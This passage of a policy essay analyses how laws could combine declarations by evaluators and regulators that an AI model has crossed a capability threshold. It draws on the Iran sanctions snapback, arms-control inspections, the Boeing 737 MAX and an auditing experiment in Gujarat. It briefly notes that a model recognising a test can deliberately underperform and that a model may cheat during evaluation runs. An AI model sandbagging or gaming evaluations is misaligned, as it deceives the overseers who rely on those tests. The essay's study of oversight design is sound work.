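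Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the principle.

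They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget the others, and that if people were once too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may have helped by offsetting that deference. For an AI trigger, it therefore matters whether the bodies that can declare are naturally too eager or too reluctant to do so. If they are too reluctant, a principle that makes them more cautious would do harm, and experience with other one-party triggers gives some reason to expect reluctance.

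### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The best-known one-party trigger comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Normally, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have stopped the old ones from returning. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) prevented this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, so that a veto would bring the sanctions back.

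- A participant with a complaint takes it to the deal's own dispute process, which has up to 35 days to resolve it, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work.
- If that fails, the participant notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
- The Council must vote within 30 days on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within 10 days, the Council's president has to.
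- If the Council doesn't adopt the draft, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day. The country that gave notice can prevent this by reporting that the issue is resolved.

A permanent member can therefore veto continued sanctions relief but can't veto the return of sanctions. France, for example, could give notice and then veto an attempt to keep the relief in place. The country giving notice doesn't have to prove anything to a judge, since the resolution refers to what that country believes.

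The United States tried first, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2020), it had the right to do so because the resolution names it as a participant and the right endures. The former US diplomat Pickering (2020) argued in a memorandum that the country had lost the right by withdrawing and had skipped required steps. The text doesn't settle the dispute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the deal has no withdrawal clause and that the resolution doesn't cover a participant that stops keeping its commitments.

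American diplomats also asked other Council members to submit the draft continuing the relief, so the United States could veto it. Crisis Group reports that none agreed. The remaining participants and the Council's president denied that the United States had a right to proceed. On 19 September, when the United States said the sanctions were back, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not act because of the uncertainty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The attempt failed even though inspectors had been reporting Iranian breaches since July 2019.

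France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the draft to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions on 19 September. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, and their proposal lost by the same margin. Sanctions returned on 27 September.

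Russia insisted that there had been no snapback and never would be, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In October, China, Iran and Russia argued in a joint letter that the three European countries had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments, and had not completed the dispute process. The British representative had already answered that the resolution required only a notification.

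The British argument seems stronger on procedure, because Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute process before they notify the Council. It is less clear whether a participant must keep its own commitments, for the same reason as in 2020. But this time UN staff notified member states that the sanctions applied again, and Iran formally objected (United Nations, 2025).

These two attempts suggest that the officials who carry out a declaration can hold an unwritten second key. The resolution let one country act alone, but that country's declaration took effect only when UN staff treated it as valid, which they did in the case where most of the Council agreed. An AI law could reduce this uncertainty by stating when a body loses its place on the list and naming a court to settle disputes about it. Without such rules, a developer that can't dispute the evidence will challenge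 the body's right to make the declaration.

### Starting alone, enforcing together

The return of the sanctions also restored a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to monitor them. Both depend on cooperation from countries that deny the sanctions exist. The committee agrees on its reports by consensus, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the committee had no chair and the panel had no members.

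On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. Guterres had proposed experts a year earlier, but the Council never approved them, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. France said it might follow the example of the countries that set up their own team after a Russian veto ended the monitoring of North Korea.

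The dispute also spread to unrelated work. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that by August the Council still hadn't agreed on who would lead its committees for the year. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told her that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the snapback, but Russia's ambassador blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that in October Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda for a briefing by the head of the UN's nuclear inspectors.

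As of that briefing, the inspectors still couldn't verify Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They had left Iran by the end of June 2025, after military attacks began and two months before the Europeans gave notice, so the snapback didn't cause this. Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but despite the sanctions, Iran still hasn't let them verify the enriched uranium.

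For AI, this means whoever can declare a crossing should not need fresh agreement to enforce the consequences. If a foreign government's declaration required a joint team to check that a developer had stopped using a model, opponents could refuse to appoint the team. It would be safer to hire the inspectors, fund them and agree on their access before anybody declares a crossing.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

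Two arms treaties show why it matters whether a council must approve a request or can only cancel it. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Because the threshold counts all members, abstentions help the country that requested the inspection.

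The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also lets any member request an inspection, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its council must vote to approve it, so abstentions help the accused. Suppose that on each council about 40% of members favour an inspection, 40% oppose it and the rest abstain. The chemical inspection goes ahead because only about 16 members vote to stop it, while the nuclear inspection fails because only about 20 vote for it. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried its rule.

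The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and as far as outsiders know, no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The more reassuring explanation is that countries obey because any member could have them inspected at short notice, but it may also be that members are afraid to use this right.

Public accusations suggest that deterrence isn't the whole explanation. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2021 a group of 45 countries used a milder procedure in the same article to question Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. These governments were willing to air their suspicions but still didn't demand an inspection.

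Members may have doubted that an inspection would work. A country has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before it must let them inside the site, and it can shield sensitive areas. A small quantity of poison is easy to move in that time. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim that they had cleared it, and the accuser might have revealed an intelligence source for no benefit. The accuser would also have to expect a demand to inspect its own laboratories. Members also had less risky options, such as asking for explanations or inviting the treaty's experts to test samples on their own territory. These explanations are hard to rank without knowing what governments discussed in private, but doubts about success and fear of retaliation explain better than deterrence does why members made accusations without demanding inspections.

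A treaty on superintelligence would face the same choice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Their outline lists challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden AI chips, but doesn't specify whether a single country could demand one. It does support independent verification by the United States and China, so either could at least gather evidence and make an accusation alone.

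Those two countries would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and with only two members, the voting rule would determine whether either could block an inspection alone. If an inspection needed a majority in favour, both would have to agree, so each could block an inspection of its own chips. If inspections went ahead unless a three-quarters majority voted to cancel them, neither country could stop one that the other wanted, because cancelling it would take both votes.

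### Why a body might keep quiet

The European countries could have started the snapback years earlier, since Iran's breaches began in 2019. They waited until seven weeks before the power expired, and another three weeks' delay would have left too little time for the 30-day process. Before the sanctions returned, the British government said it had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors and negotiated seriously. The threat was useful for bargaining until the European countries carried it out. The resolution also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal.

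An AI evaluator might behave the same way. It could tell a developer privately that it will declare a crossing unless the safeguards improve, then stay silent in return for some improvement. This might be a good bargain, but other developers and the public would not learn that a model had crossed the threshold. An expiry date would push the evaluator to decide, though it could also lead the evaluator to declare a crossing too soon, on weak evidence.

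Bodies can also wait for each other. Suppose every body on the list knows that a model has crossed. Declaring costs the declarant 20, through lost access or retaliation, and if nobody declares, each body suffers a loss of 100. A body on its own would pay 20 to avoid losing 100. With several bodies, each hopes that another will pay. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, the chance that *nobody* declares is

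(20/100)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

That is 4% with two bodies, 9% with three and 13% with five. Adding bodies makes this kind of miss more common, even though it lowers the chance that they all overlook the evidence. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models government agencies that could do the same job. Having several agencies helps most when none closely shares the government's goals. If even one does, adding more can reduce performance, because agencies leave the work to each other. An evaluator that cares as much as the law's designers about missed crossings might therefore work harder as the only evaluator than as one of five.

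Sagan (2004) makes a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra guards may slack off because they expect others to act, and managers who feel safer with more guards may take greater risks. Extra guards can also cause accidents or be threats themselves. Both papers are about reasoning and organisation in other fields, so they can't show how often AI evaluators would wait for each other, but the incentives look similar.

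A simple remedy is to require every body to file a signed yes or no each quarter, along with its evidence. An evaluator that had found a crossing would then have to report it or lie. The bodies could also see from the filings whether the others had looked.

A body may also keep quiet to protect its reputation. Suppose people see an 80% chance that an evaluator is careful and a 20% chance that it is alarmist. A careful evaluator raises false alarms on 5% of models that have not crossed the threshold, and an alarmist one does so on 30%. Both detect 80% of crossings, and one model in ten has crossed. People would then give the evaluator's first declaration a 47% chance of being right. If it proves false, they would raise the chance that the evaluator is alarmist to 60% and give its next declaration a 31% chance of being right. After a second false alarm, they would give the following declaration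 a 24% chance.

The harm can spread to other bodies if people blame the trigger instead of the evaluator, so the law should require publication of who made each declaration and what came of it. A failed attempt can also weaken later ones for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Iran's Foreign Ministry cited the Council's refusal to recognise the American notification of 2020 when it disputed the European one in 2025.

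An evaluator that wants to protect its record will declare only clear crossings, the ones other bodies are most likely to catch without its help. For evaluators to declare in doubtful cases too, the law would have to protect them from the consequences of an honest mistake, for instance by judging an evaluator on all its quarterly reports and guaranteeing its access to the developer for a few years after a false alarm.

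## Which bodies must be captured to silence or misuse each design

A captured evaluator acts for somebody else, unlike one that keeps quiet to protect its own record. A developer that wants to keep using a model will try to prevent a true declaration that the model has crossed the threshold. A rival that wants the developer restricted, or a minister with a grudge against it, will try to force a false declaration. The rule for combining verdicts determines how many bodies each must capture.

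### Counting the bodies

Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, someone who controls *k* bodies can force a declaration whatever the others find. To prevent one, they must control *n* − *k* + 1 bodies, so that fewer than *k* remain free. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed *n*, making a rule harder to silence also makes it easier to misuse.

The percentages below are based on the assumptions that each body has an independent 20% chance of being open to capture and that the attacker finds every open body.

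| Rule | Bodies needed to silence it | Bodies needed to force a false declaration | Silencing possible | Forcing possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Two-key (2-of-2) | 1 | 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any-party (1-of-3) | 3 | 1 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

An attacker can silence a two-key rule if either body is open to capture, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and can force a declaration only if both are, which has a probability of 0.2² = 4%. The 2-of-5 rule, which did very well earlier when honest error was the only problem, is still almost impossible to silence, but an attacker could force a false declaration in more than a quarter of cases.

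An attacker who captures too few bodies to control the result can still make errors more likely. If a developer captures one body under the 2-of-3 rule and makes it always say no, the other two must both say yes, and at the detection rates used earlier the rule catches 64% of crossings instead of 89.6%. If a rival captures one body and makes it always say yes, a mistaken yes from either of the others causes a false alarm, and false alarms rise from 0.73% of reviews to 9.75%.

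The table also treats silencing a body and turning it against a developer as equally easy, which seems wrong for today's evaluators, since they rely on developers for access. Suppose a developer had a 40% chance of silencing each body, while a rival had only a 5% chance of making each one raise a false alarm. The developer could then block a declaration in 64% of cases under the two-key rule and 6.4% under the any-party trigger, while the rival could force a false one in 0.25% and 14.3%. The any-party trigger looks considerably better on these figures. A false declaration is also easier to correct, because it leaves a public document that the developer's lawyers will attack, whereas silencing may leave no trace.

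In the two-key row, outside bodies hold both keys. If the developer holds one instead, it can block a declaration without capturing anyone, and a rival can't force one without the developer's help. A developer that wants a false declaration, as Microsoft feared OpenAI might, only has to capture the verifier, so its chance of getting one is 20% rather than 4%.

### One funder, one government or one set of records

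The percentages for several bodies assume that the bodies are independent of each other, and often they aren't. If one industry fund pays three evaluators and the developers control its budget, the developers can pressure all three by threatening to cut it. CAISI, the NSA and the Commerce Department all answer to the president, so a law that gave each of them a key would put all three keys under the president's control. The government restricted Fable 5 through one department's letter, so it may not even need the other two.

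If the bodies are always captured together or not at all, both figures in every row of the table become 20%. A weaker link also makes the any-party trigger easier to silence. If there is a 10% chance that the bodies' outcomes are linked in this way, and they are otherwise independent, an attacker can silence the trigger in 2.7% of cases, more than three times the 0.8% in the table. If that chance is 50%, the figure rises to 10.4%, the same as for three independent bodies under a majority rule.

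Shared data differs from shared money because the developer doesn't have to approach any of the evaluators. It can omit test runs that suggest the threshold was crossed from the records it sends them, and they may all honestly report that they found nothing. A rival has no access to the developer's logs, so it can't alter the records to produce a false finding. Relying on one developer's data therefore mainly makes silencing easier.

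### A regulator that hears one side

An attacker can put pressure on a rebuttable trigger at two points, the declaration and the ruling on the rebuttal. A developer that has captured the regulator can stop it from declaring a crossing or get it to accept a weak rebuttal. A rival or minister who has captured the regulator can get it to declare a crossing falsely and reject the developer's good rebuttal. If the regulator judges rebuttals to its own declarations, capturing that one body is enough to silence or misuse the trigger, so the chance of each is 20%.

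Moving the rebuttals to an independent tribunal makes these figures the same as the two-key rule's. A false declaration survives only if the attacker has captured both the regulator and the tribunal (4%), but a developer can escape a true one by capturing either (36%). The tribunal protects well against a vindictive regulator but slightly worsens the problem of a timid one.

An honest regulator can also wrongly accept a rebuttal because nobody argues against the developer. The developer knows which of its tests point to a crossing, and it chooses what to submit. If selective evidence raised the success rate of false rebuttals from the earlier example's 10% to 40%, the procedure would catch 57% of crossings (95% × 60%) instead of 85.5%. The law could require the developer to submit every run of the relevant tests and let the declaration stand if any were missing. It could also fund an outside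 evaluator to argue the other side.

### What Boeing told the FAA

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a verifier can depend on the applicant's account. Boeing needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was a strong safeguard in principle because either party could have stopped the plane. The FAA certified it in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

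In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight control software that pushed the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic majority staff, found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. That classification would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA, so the applicant's description of the software helped determine how closely the verifier examined it.

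Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. The FAA's flight-test staff knew, but according to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing did not point out the revisions to the agency's certification engineers. The Columbian reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment told investigators he was unaware of the increase when he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system itself. Another FAA official, who also hadn't heard about the changes, approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals. The FAA never received a Boeing analysis that rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic, though extremely unlikely.

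The timing made an independent check even harder, because a refusal so late in the process would have been extremely expensive. Boeing sent its formal risk assessments for MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process, and FAA managers told investigators that this "isn't unusual" (AINonline (2020)).

The FAA also authorised Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs met its requirements. The House report describes one who raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes and never reached the FAA.

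The House staff attribute the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", citing cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Their report is partisan, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The evidence that the FAA lacked information is stronger, because it also comes from the Department of Transportation's inspector general. The inspector general's audit concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's structure did not give the employees acting for the FAA enough independence. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The process itself therefore let Boeing, the applicant, control much of what the FAA knew as verifier.

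An AI developer could do something similar by describing a new training method as a small update to a model that the verifier has already reviewed. The verifier would need a list of all changes, including any the developer considers minor, and one office that receives both the test results and the safety case. The verifier would also need the evidence early, because seeing it only a week before a release will put it under heavy pressure to agree.

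### Splitting the job between regulators

In theory, dividing the evidence between regulators can make capture less profitable. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies regulators who can be bribed to stay silent. A government can keep them honest by making honest reporting worth at least as much to them as the bribe. The paper shows that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can weaken this requirement and improve social welfare.

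Suppose, for example, that one agency checks a developer's computing records and another tests its models. The first agency's silence is worth $100 million to the developer if the model tests look weak and $500 million if they look damning. If the first agency saw all the evidence, it could charge $500 million whenever the tests were damning. But it sees only the computing records and doesn't know how the tests look, so it can't ask for more than $100 million if it wants an offer the developer will accept either way. A smaller reward is then enough to keep it honest.

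The result depends on this caution, since Laffont and Martimort assume that regulators make "safe" offers, which the regulated firm accepts whatever its private circumstances. If the first agency thinks the two cases equally likely, demanding $500 million and being refused half the time would bring it $250 million on average. The result doesn't cover a greedy agency, which would take that gamble.

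The regulators must also compete instead of agreeing on a joint price, and they must have different information. Two agencies that read the same summary from the developer would both know what their silence was worth, so they would not be separate in practice. When these requirements are met, the paper's result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of events change, but the model is theoretical and does not estimate how much capture a split would prevent.

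Separating regulators also has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that a firm with two regulators instead of one keeps less of the profit it earns from knowing more than they do, but that the economy uses its resources less efficiently. For AI, this might mean that two agencies together discourage harmless research.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

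The best evidence on how to keep evaluators honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor that the plant hired and paid. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false readings could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the readings, so auditors were presumably inventing some of them.

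Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new rules ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
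- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of those plants, so they could compare both groups' reports with independent readings.

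Under the old rules, auditors hid a great deal of pollution. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found that 59% did. They put 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where the checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors still reported 39% of the reformed plants as just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the checks.

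About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, apparently because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It disconnected or threatened to close more than 70% of plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but fewer than 10% of those within one and a half times the limit.

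Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so nobody can say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

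### From factories to AI models

Gujarat's old rules included rotation, certification and a threat of expulsion, but they failed while the plants chose and paid the auditors. An AI law may therefore not get honest evaluations just by asking evaluators to declare their independence. The experiment also suggests that an evaluator with a poor record might do good work under different terms, which matters because AI evaluation has so few experts.

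Better terms could help more than a better voting rule. If they cut each body's chance of being open to capture from 20% to 4%, the same proportion by which false reports fell, a developer could block a declaration under a two-key rule in about 8% of cases instead of 36%. A declaration could be forced under the any-party trigger in 11.5% of cases instead of 48.8%. The Gujarat evidence gives some support to the two-key estimate, because the problem there was auditors staying silent. It gives almost none to the any-party estimate, because the plants' rivals weren't paying auditors to exaggerate.

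The repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. Two people using the same instrument at the same outlet should get roughly the same pollution reading, so the researchers could treat the second reading as the truth. But careful AI evaluators can disagree widely, as the spread of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. If their pay depended on agreeing with the checker, they would learn to copy the checker's convention, including its mistakes. A repeat check couldn't establish whether the pace of research had doubled.

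Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas a developer facing a lottery among three or four AI evaluators could cultivate all of them. An evaluator might also need months to understand a developer's systems, so a new draw every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about the client is expensive, but these also give a developer more time to win its evaluator over.

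Scheduled visits are a weakness in both settings, because a plant that knew the date of an audit could run its cleaning equipment that day, and a model that recognises a test can deliberately underperform. Unannounced visits help with the first problem but not much with the second.

Finally, the plants cleaned up only where accurate reports led to heavy penalties. Likewise, a developer has little reason to change its behaviour after an honest finding that a threshold has been crossed if that finding has no consequences.

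### Remedies for evaluator shopping

The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would review the developer's risk report rather than rule on a threshold, but would face similar pressure. Because developers would choose their own evaluators, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator and the most generous assessment. Its suggested remedies overlap with those in Gujarat, although it presents most of them as possibilities rather than requirements.

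Random assignment is the most direct way to prevent evaluator shopping, because a reputation for leniency no longer wins clients. Anthropic would have government agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. If assignment applied only in those cases, somebody would have to decide which cases were high-stakes, and developers would still choose their evaluators in the rest. An evaluator that hoped to be chosen for the rest would have a reason to be lenient in the assigned cases too.

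Pooled funding stops an evaluator from losing income when it displeases one client. Anthropic mentions government money and a common industry fund. The industry fund would protect an evaluator from pressure by a single developer but not by all of them together, and a developer that dominated the fund might use it against a smaller rival. A levy fixed by law for several years, and spent by a board with no developers on it, would be safer. Government money avoids the developers' influence but exposes every evaluator to pressure from the same ministers, so it would be better for a law with several key-holders to fund some of them from each source.

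The rating agency would judge evaluators on preset criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. This suits AI better than Gujarat's accuracy bonus in one respect, because an agency can judge an argument without knowing the right answer. But a well-argued report can rest on badly run tests. The agency would also be an attractive target for capture, because whoever controlled it could influence several key-holders at once by marking down the evaluators that declared crossings, or those that didn't.

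Cooling-off periods, which were not part of the Gujarat reform, address conflicts of interest created by future jobs. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year may not want to annoy it, and one who hopes to join its rival may be tempted to judge it harshly. Banning such moves for a year or two weakens both incentives. It also makes evaluation a less attractive career for people whom developers would pay far more, and a long ban could shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Anthropic also suggests disclosing funding, shareholdings and board seats, which wouldn't have that drawback but would only reveal conflicts of interest, not remove them.

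None of these remedies would check an evaluator's measurements the way the engineering colleges did. A law could add such a check by requiring developers to keep a copy of each model an evaluator has tested and having a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests on that copy. The second evaluator could find out whether the first had run the tests and reported all the results, but it couldn't settle how to score a run in which the model cheated.

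## Deadlock, delay and what silence means

Even honest and competent bodies can fail to produce a decision. Suppose a developer reports that the pace of its research has doubled, and a law requires CAISI to confirm this before a ban takes effect. CAISI might study the evidence and disagree with the developer, or still be studying it six months later. Somebody might also dispute whether CAISI has the authority to confirm the claim.

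A dispute over who holds the key could easily arise. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and that the Trump administration had changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. If an older law had given the institute a key by name, a developer's lawyers could have argued that CAISI had not inherited it. A similar dispute defeated the American attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran in 2020.

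These failures need different remedies, though they look the same to an outsider because in each case nobody declares a crossing and the developer carries on. A tie-breaker can settle a disagreement once both bodies have answered. A deadline ends the wait for a slow body but doesn't resolve a disagreement. If the bodies disagree about who holds a key, they need a court that can rule quickly.

### What each extra key rules out

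*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines veto players as the individuals or bodies whose agreement is required to change the status quo. Both key-holders under a two-key rule are veto players, but none of the three parties under a 2-of-3 rule is, since any two can act without the third. Adding a veto player can't make change easier and often makes it harder, because every veto player must prefer the new arrangement to the existing one.

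Suppose the key-holders must agree on how long a ban should last as well as on whether a model has crossed the threshold. No ban is in place, and each key-holder prefers whatever length is closest to its ideal. The regulator's ideal is 100 days, so it would accept any ban shorter than 200 days. The trade ministry's ideal is 30 days, so it would accept only a ban shorter than 60 days, and that becomes the limit on what the two can agree. If the finance ministry also gets a key and its ideal is 10 days, the limit falls to 20. A fourth key-holder that thinks the developer already faces too many restrictions would block any ban.

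Adding a key-holder sometimes makes no difference. A science ministry that wanted a 50-day ban would accept anything up to 100 days, so giving it a key alongside the regulator and the trade ministry would leave the limit at 60. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because its position lies between those of the existing players. But his theory covers only what players want, and key-holders must also judge what the evidence shows. A ministry with moderate views could still misread the tests and block a correct declaration. A law can prevent haggling over the ban's length by fixing it in advance, so that the bodies have to agree only on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

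Tsebelis gives a real example of removing vetoes. European governments used to make decisions in the Council of Ministers by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act, which he says they signed in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. They then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. The voting rule probably doesn't fully explain this, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted a single market strongly.

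People blocked by a veto may also look for a procedure that avoids it. When President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that France's right-wing majority wanted, the majority introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto. An American government could similarly ignore a refusal from CAISI if a law gave CAISI a key but left the Commerce Department free to impose the same restrictions by letter. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted Fable 5, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

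### How long the keys take

Suppose each body takes 60 days on average to reach an answer, and the times are independent and exponentially distributed. A body that hasn't answered yet will then take another 60 days on average, however long it has already worked. Two bodies working in sequence take 60 + 60 = 120 days on average.

If both start at once, the first answer arrives after 30 days on average, because two bodies are twice as likely as one to finish on any given day. The other body needs another 60 days, for a total of 90. With three bodies, the first answer arrives after 60/3 = 20 days. In general, the average wait for the *k*-th answer out of *n* is

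60 × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)) days

The table gives the average time to declare a crossing if all the bodies find one, and the average time to clear a model if none do. The middle column shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow during the wait for a declaration. It assumes that this length doubles every four months, roughly the rate the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic reported in May and June 2026.

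| Arrangement | Days to declare | Growth in task length | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 60 | 41% | 60 |
| Two-key, in sequence | 120 | 100% | 60 |
| Two-key, in parallel | 90 | 68% | 30 |
| 2-of-3 | 50 | 33% | 50 |
| Any-party (1-of-3) | 20 | 12% | 110 |

By the time two bodies have reviewed a case one after the other, the newest models might be able to complete tasks twice as long as those the reviewed model can handle. Declaring the threshold crossed could still be useful, particularly if the declaration also restricted the developer's later models, but a ban on the reviewed model alone might come too late to matter.

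The any-party trigger is the fastest rule for declaring a crossing but the slowest for ruling one out, because all three bodies must first answer no. Under this trigger, a developer that had to wait for clearance before using a new model would wait almost four months on average. The 2-of-3 rule is faster than a single body in both directions, since it doesn't have to wait for the slowest of the three when the first two agree.

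These gains depend on the bodies finishing at different times. If every body took exactly 60 days, all the arrangements in the table would take 60 days except two keys in sequence, which would still take 120 days to declare a crossing. Adding reviewers speeds up a decision only if the reviewers are causing the delay, so the gains would also disappear if all the bodies were waiting for the same computing records from the developer.

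### Who gains from silence

Slow bodies will miss a deadline even if it is set in law. With the times assumed above, one body misses a 60-day deadline 37% of the time, and at least one of two bodies misses it 60% of the time. The deadline would have to be 138 days for a single body to meet it 90% of the time. The silence rule would therefore decide a large share of cases under any deadline short enough to be useful.

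A law could treat silence as no declaration, declare a crossing automatically, or refer the case to another body with its own deadline. The table compares these rules for a single reviewing body that detects 80% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 5% of the reviews it completes. In the last column, the developer answers questions so slowly that the average review takes 120 days instead of 60, while the deadline stays at 60 days.

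| If the body misses its deadline | Detects a true crossing | False alarm | Detects a crossing if the developer stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declaration | 51% | 3% | 31% |
| Automatic declaration | 87% | 40% | 92% |
| Referral to a second body for 60 days, then no declaration | 69% | 4% | 51% |

If silence means no declaration, a developer whose model has crossed the threshold can cut its chance of a ban from 51% to 31% by stalling. Even if the reviewer eventually finds the crossing, a 60-day delay saves the developer $300 million if the ban costs $5 million a day, so the developer could afford to spend a lot on lawyers who dispute every request for records.

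An automatic declaration removes this incentive, because stalling would raise the chance of a ban. A developer whose model hadn't crossed the threshold would have an even stronger reason to cooperate, because its risk of a false declaration would rise from 40% to 63%. But the regulator could restrict a model by doing nothing. A minister who disliked a company could leave its model unreviewed, and an agency short of staff would impose bans on models that nobody had examined.

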